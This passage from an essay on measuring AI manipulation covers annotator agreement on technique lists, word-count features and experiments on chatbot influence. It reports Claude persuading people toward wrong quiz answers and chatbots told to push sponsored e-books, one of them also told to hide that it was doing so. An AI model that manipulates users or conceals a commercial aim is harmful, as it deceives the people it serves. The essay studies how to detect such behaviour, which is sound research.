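The categories needn't be mutually exclusive if coders can record several techniques for the same message, but the coders still have to agree on whether each technique is present. *CLAIM* (2025), a study of manipulation in courtroom dialogues, allowed several labels from a list of 11 techniques. Agreement on 100 dialogues was only 0.41 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The researchers tried to keep only the cases on which most annotators agreed. That makes the labels more trustworthy, but it removes the difficult cases that a classifier will be given in use.

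Better categories wouldn't remove all the disagreement, because people also differ over what counts as manipulation. For *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained annotators rated how manipulative 17 conversations were on a scale from 1 to 5, without using technique labels, and gave the same score to 35.3 per cent. Their alpha was 0.61, which is higher than that percentage might suggest because this version of alpha counts near misses as partial agreement. Seventeen conversations are too few for a precise figure.

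A list also doesn't have to be complete to help testers think of things to try. A tester with a list of 40 techniques will probably try more of them than one who starts from nothing. If the tester catches the chatbot inventing a deadline, that finding is valid whatever the list leaves out. The list's omissions become a problem only when the tester finds nothing and reports that the chatbot is safe.

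The 1994 critics were also judging research that tried to explain how people choose their messages, so it had to compare how often they used each strategy. A safety team, by contrast, may only need to know whether a reply is manipulative. Two coders can agree on that even if one labels the reply guilt and the other labels it social pressure.

*When Agents Persuade* (2026) supports this distinction. Two pairs of annotators who judged only whether articles were propaganda agreed at kappas of 0.85 and 0.81. The researchers then turned to six specific techniques and dropped one, "Doubt", because agreement on it was low.

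So overlap between categories matters less for detecting harm than it did for the older research, but missing categories matter more. Overlooking a rare strategy will make a researcher's percentages slightly wrong, but it may lead a safety team to miss a technique that can empty someone's bank account.

### Stating a principle and counting what doesn't fit

List makers could begin by stating the principle that separates their categories. For a hotel-booking chatbot, they might use a series of yes-or-no questions. Did the chatbot say something false? If not, did it leave out something the customer would want to know? If not, did it press the customer to decide before she had time to think? Each reply would then belong to exactly one category, set by the first yes or, if there is none, by the three noes.

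One drawback of this scheme is that a coder can't answer the first two questions from the transcript alone, since somebody has to find out how many rooms the hotel really had. The scheme is also crude, because it counts a fake deadline and a fake medical degree alike as saying something false. The replies with three noes may also include manipulation that none of the questions covers, such as playing on a customer's loneliness, so someone still has to check those replies for gaps in the list.

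Makers of AI manipulation lists need an "other" category only for manipulative messages that fit no label, and they need to report how many messages end up in it. *BanglaRhet* (2026), which classifies techniques in Bangla political speech, uses "None" mostly for passages with no technique, but sometimes for borderline language that meets no single definition. If the share of "None" rose, a reader couldn't tell whether politicians were using fewer techniques or had found new ones.

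Researchers sometimes drop the "none of the above" category. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) built a list of therapeutic techniques from 37,453 phrases describing what a chatbot did in 606 conversations, then left the category out because it isn't testable. Coders can't check a message against a definition that doesn't exist, but they can count the messages that meet none of the other definitions, and that count is the most direct sign that a list has gaps.

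A company can estimate its classifier's miss rate by having people read a random sample of the replies the classifier passed. Suppose the 100 manipulative messages in the invented case are among 1,000 replies. The classifier flags 72 of them and nothing else, which leaves 928 replies, 28 of them manipulative. Someone who read a random 300 of the 928 would expect to find about 9 manipulative ones. Scaling that up gives an estimate of about 28 missed messages, or a recall of about 72 per cent.

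List makers should choose dialogues for human annotators at random. *CogManip* instead ranked dialogues by how densely they contained the listed strategies, according to automatic scores, and used the ranking to select a range of intensities. That is sensible for checking the scores, but a dialogue full of unlisted tactics would rank near the bottom, so the annotators might never notice that the list had missed something.

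Random checks are slow, especially when manipulation is rare. If only 1 in 1,000 of the passed replies were manipulative, someone who read 300 of them would find none about three times out of four. Readers also need a general definition of manipulation to recognize a technique that isn't on the list, and they will sometimes disagree about it.

### Reporting agreement for each label

Researchers should report agreement for each label, because one kappa for a whole list can hide unreliable labels. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations with AI, reports agreement for each dimension of its scheme and how often each dimension occurs. For instance, a human coder and an AI model both found "validation" in all 19 cases they coded. They agreed perfectly, but kappa is undefined because chance agreement is 100 per cent when both coders always say yes, so the formula divides zero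 by zero.

The study therefore also gives a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50 per cent for yes-or-no decisions. Validation scores a perfect 1 on this measure, but the 19 cases don't show that either coder would notice if validation were absent. Readers can see this only because the researchers also published how common validation was.

Reporting agreement for each label takes a lot of coding. If a technique appears in 1 per cent of messages, coders have to read about 1,000 to find ten examples. Reporting each label's agreement also gives researchers a reason to remove the labels with the worst figures, as happened with "Doubt". Removing an unreliable label is honest, but after that the detector can no longer identify attempts to spread doubt. The researchers should say so whenever they report that a text contains no technique.

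### Trying the list on new messages

Makers should test a list on messages they didn't use to build it, because coders who agree well on one set of messages may agree less well on another.

A classifier needs the same kind of trial. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes one that detects 23 persuasion techniques. The researchers tested it in nine languages, three of which it wasn't trained on. They scored it by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the classifier's alarms that are correct. Out of a maximum of 100, it scored 41.8 with all the techniques pooled and 23.7 when each technique counted equally. The lower score suggests that the classifier did worse on rare techniques. Both scores average over all nine languages, so they don't show how much harder the three new ones were.

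People need to label new examples for each new setting. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments on public policy, finance and health, but had checked their judging model only on policy conversations, so they counted manipulative cues only in those. That was the right decision, though it left them with no counts for finance or health.

### Counting words instead of naming techniques

Coding message features, as Daniel O'Keefe proposed, could reduce disagreement because a feature can have a much simpler definition than a technique. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used features so simple that a computer could count them in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*.

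Their main experiment had 1,242 participants in the United States. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and the other 354 acted as persuaders. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders won £10 bonuses.

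The table shows how often quiz takers chose the answer that the persuader was arguing for:

| | Claude | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| **All questions** | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| **Arguing for the right answer** | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| **Arguing for the wrong answer** | 45.7% | 35.4% |

A persuader who said nothing would score about 50 per cent overall. Quiz takers working alone were right about 70 per cent of the time, so they would have chosen the persuader's answer roughly 70 per cent of the time when it was right and 30 per cent when it was wrong. Claude's lead over human persuaders was widest when it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers' accuracy then fell to 55.1 per cent, compared with 62.4 per cent when a human argued for the wrong answer.

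To explain Claude's lead, Liu and colleagues measured five features of the persuaders' messages: the number of words, how positive the wording was, and how often hedges, boosters and maximizers appeared. Hedges, such as "maybe", express caution. Boosters, such as "very", add emphasis, and maximizers, such as "absolutely", express the highest degree. A feature could help explain the lead if Claude used it more than people did and quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used it more.

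When Liu and colleagues analysed all five features together, only maximizers clearly met both conditions. Maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's lead of roughly 8 over the human persuaders. Claude also wrote much more, about 70 words per question against their 14. Length accounted for an estimated 4.8 points, but that estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero. The analysis therefore doesn't show that maximizers matter more than length.

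Claude used only about 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than people did, or roughly one extra maximizer per quiz. One more "absolutely" is unlikely to have changed many answers by itself. Maximizers probably occur alongside something else that persuades, such as a confident tone. Liu and colleagues accept that maximizers may stand in for features they didn't measure. To test whether the words themselves have an effect, researchers could randomly add them to some messages and remove them from others.

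The word lists also have gaps and include words with other uses, so the counts may not measure what they are meant to, even though any computer will produce the same ones. The list of eight maximizers omits "definitely", although Liu and colleagues give it as an example of a maximizer and Claude used it repeatedly in the chats they published. The list of boosters includes "right" and "well", so "Right, it's a famous painting" would count as emphatic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this list may be unreliable for such reasons.

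A second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, also linked maximizers to compliance. DeepSeek used them more often than Claude but was less persuasive on the kinds of question that both experiments included, with compliance of 62.6 per cent against 67.2. Ranking the two models by maximizers alone would therefore have put them in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues didn't randomly assign people between the two experiments, so this comparison is weaker than the one between Claude and the human persuaders.

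Word counts also can't show whether a message is true, so someone still has to decide whether it misled anybody.

### Measuring what happens to people

Researchers can also measure how much an AI system changes what people do, without naming its techniques. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a large catalogue. They had randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick one about 20 per cent of the time. Because the sponsored books were no better on average than the others, a much higher rate had to come from the promotion.

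| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| **Search page with sponsored books near the top** | 22.4% |
| **Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally** | 26.8% |
| **Chatbot told to promote sponsored books** | 61.2% |
| **The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels** | 55.5% |
| **Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so** | 40.7% |

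These figures include the effect of any technique the chatbots used, listed or not. They also show that the warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to people's choices, which can't be learned from a list of techniques.

But an effect on people isn't proof of manipulation, since a bookseller's honest enthusiasm can also sell a book. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of their book, those in every group were about equally likely to keep the book, so the promotion didn't seem to leave people with books they valued less. The best evidence of manipulation in this experiment is that the chatbot in the last row hid its purpose. The researchers know this because they wrote its instructions, but an outsider testing a commercial chatbot might not know whether it was hiding one.

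Akbulut and colleagues measured both techniques and effects, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In the conversations about public policy, the version of the model told to manipulate used manipulative cues in more than three times as many replies as the version given only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to sign a petition. Both versions had more effect than cards that presented one side of the issue.

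Experiments like these need thousands of people, and the results may apply only to the setting studied. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Researchers also can't ethically cause serious harm, so Akbulut and colleagues used invented investment funds and food supplements, with only small bonuses at stake. Researchers who measure only effects also miss failed attempts. A chatbot that tries to frighten a patient into buying a supplement has done something wrong even if the patient ignores it, and researchers need a description of the technique to count that attempt.
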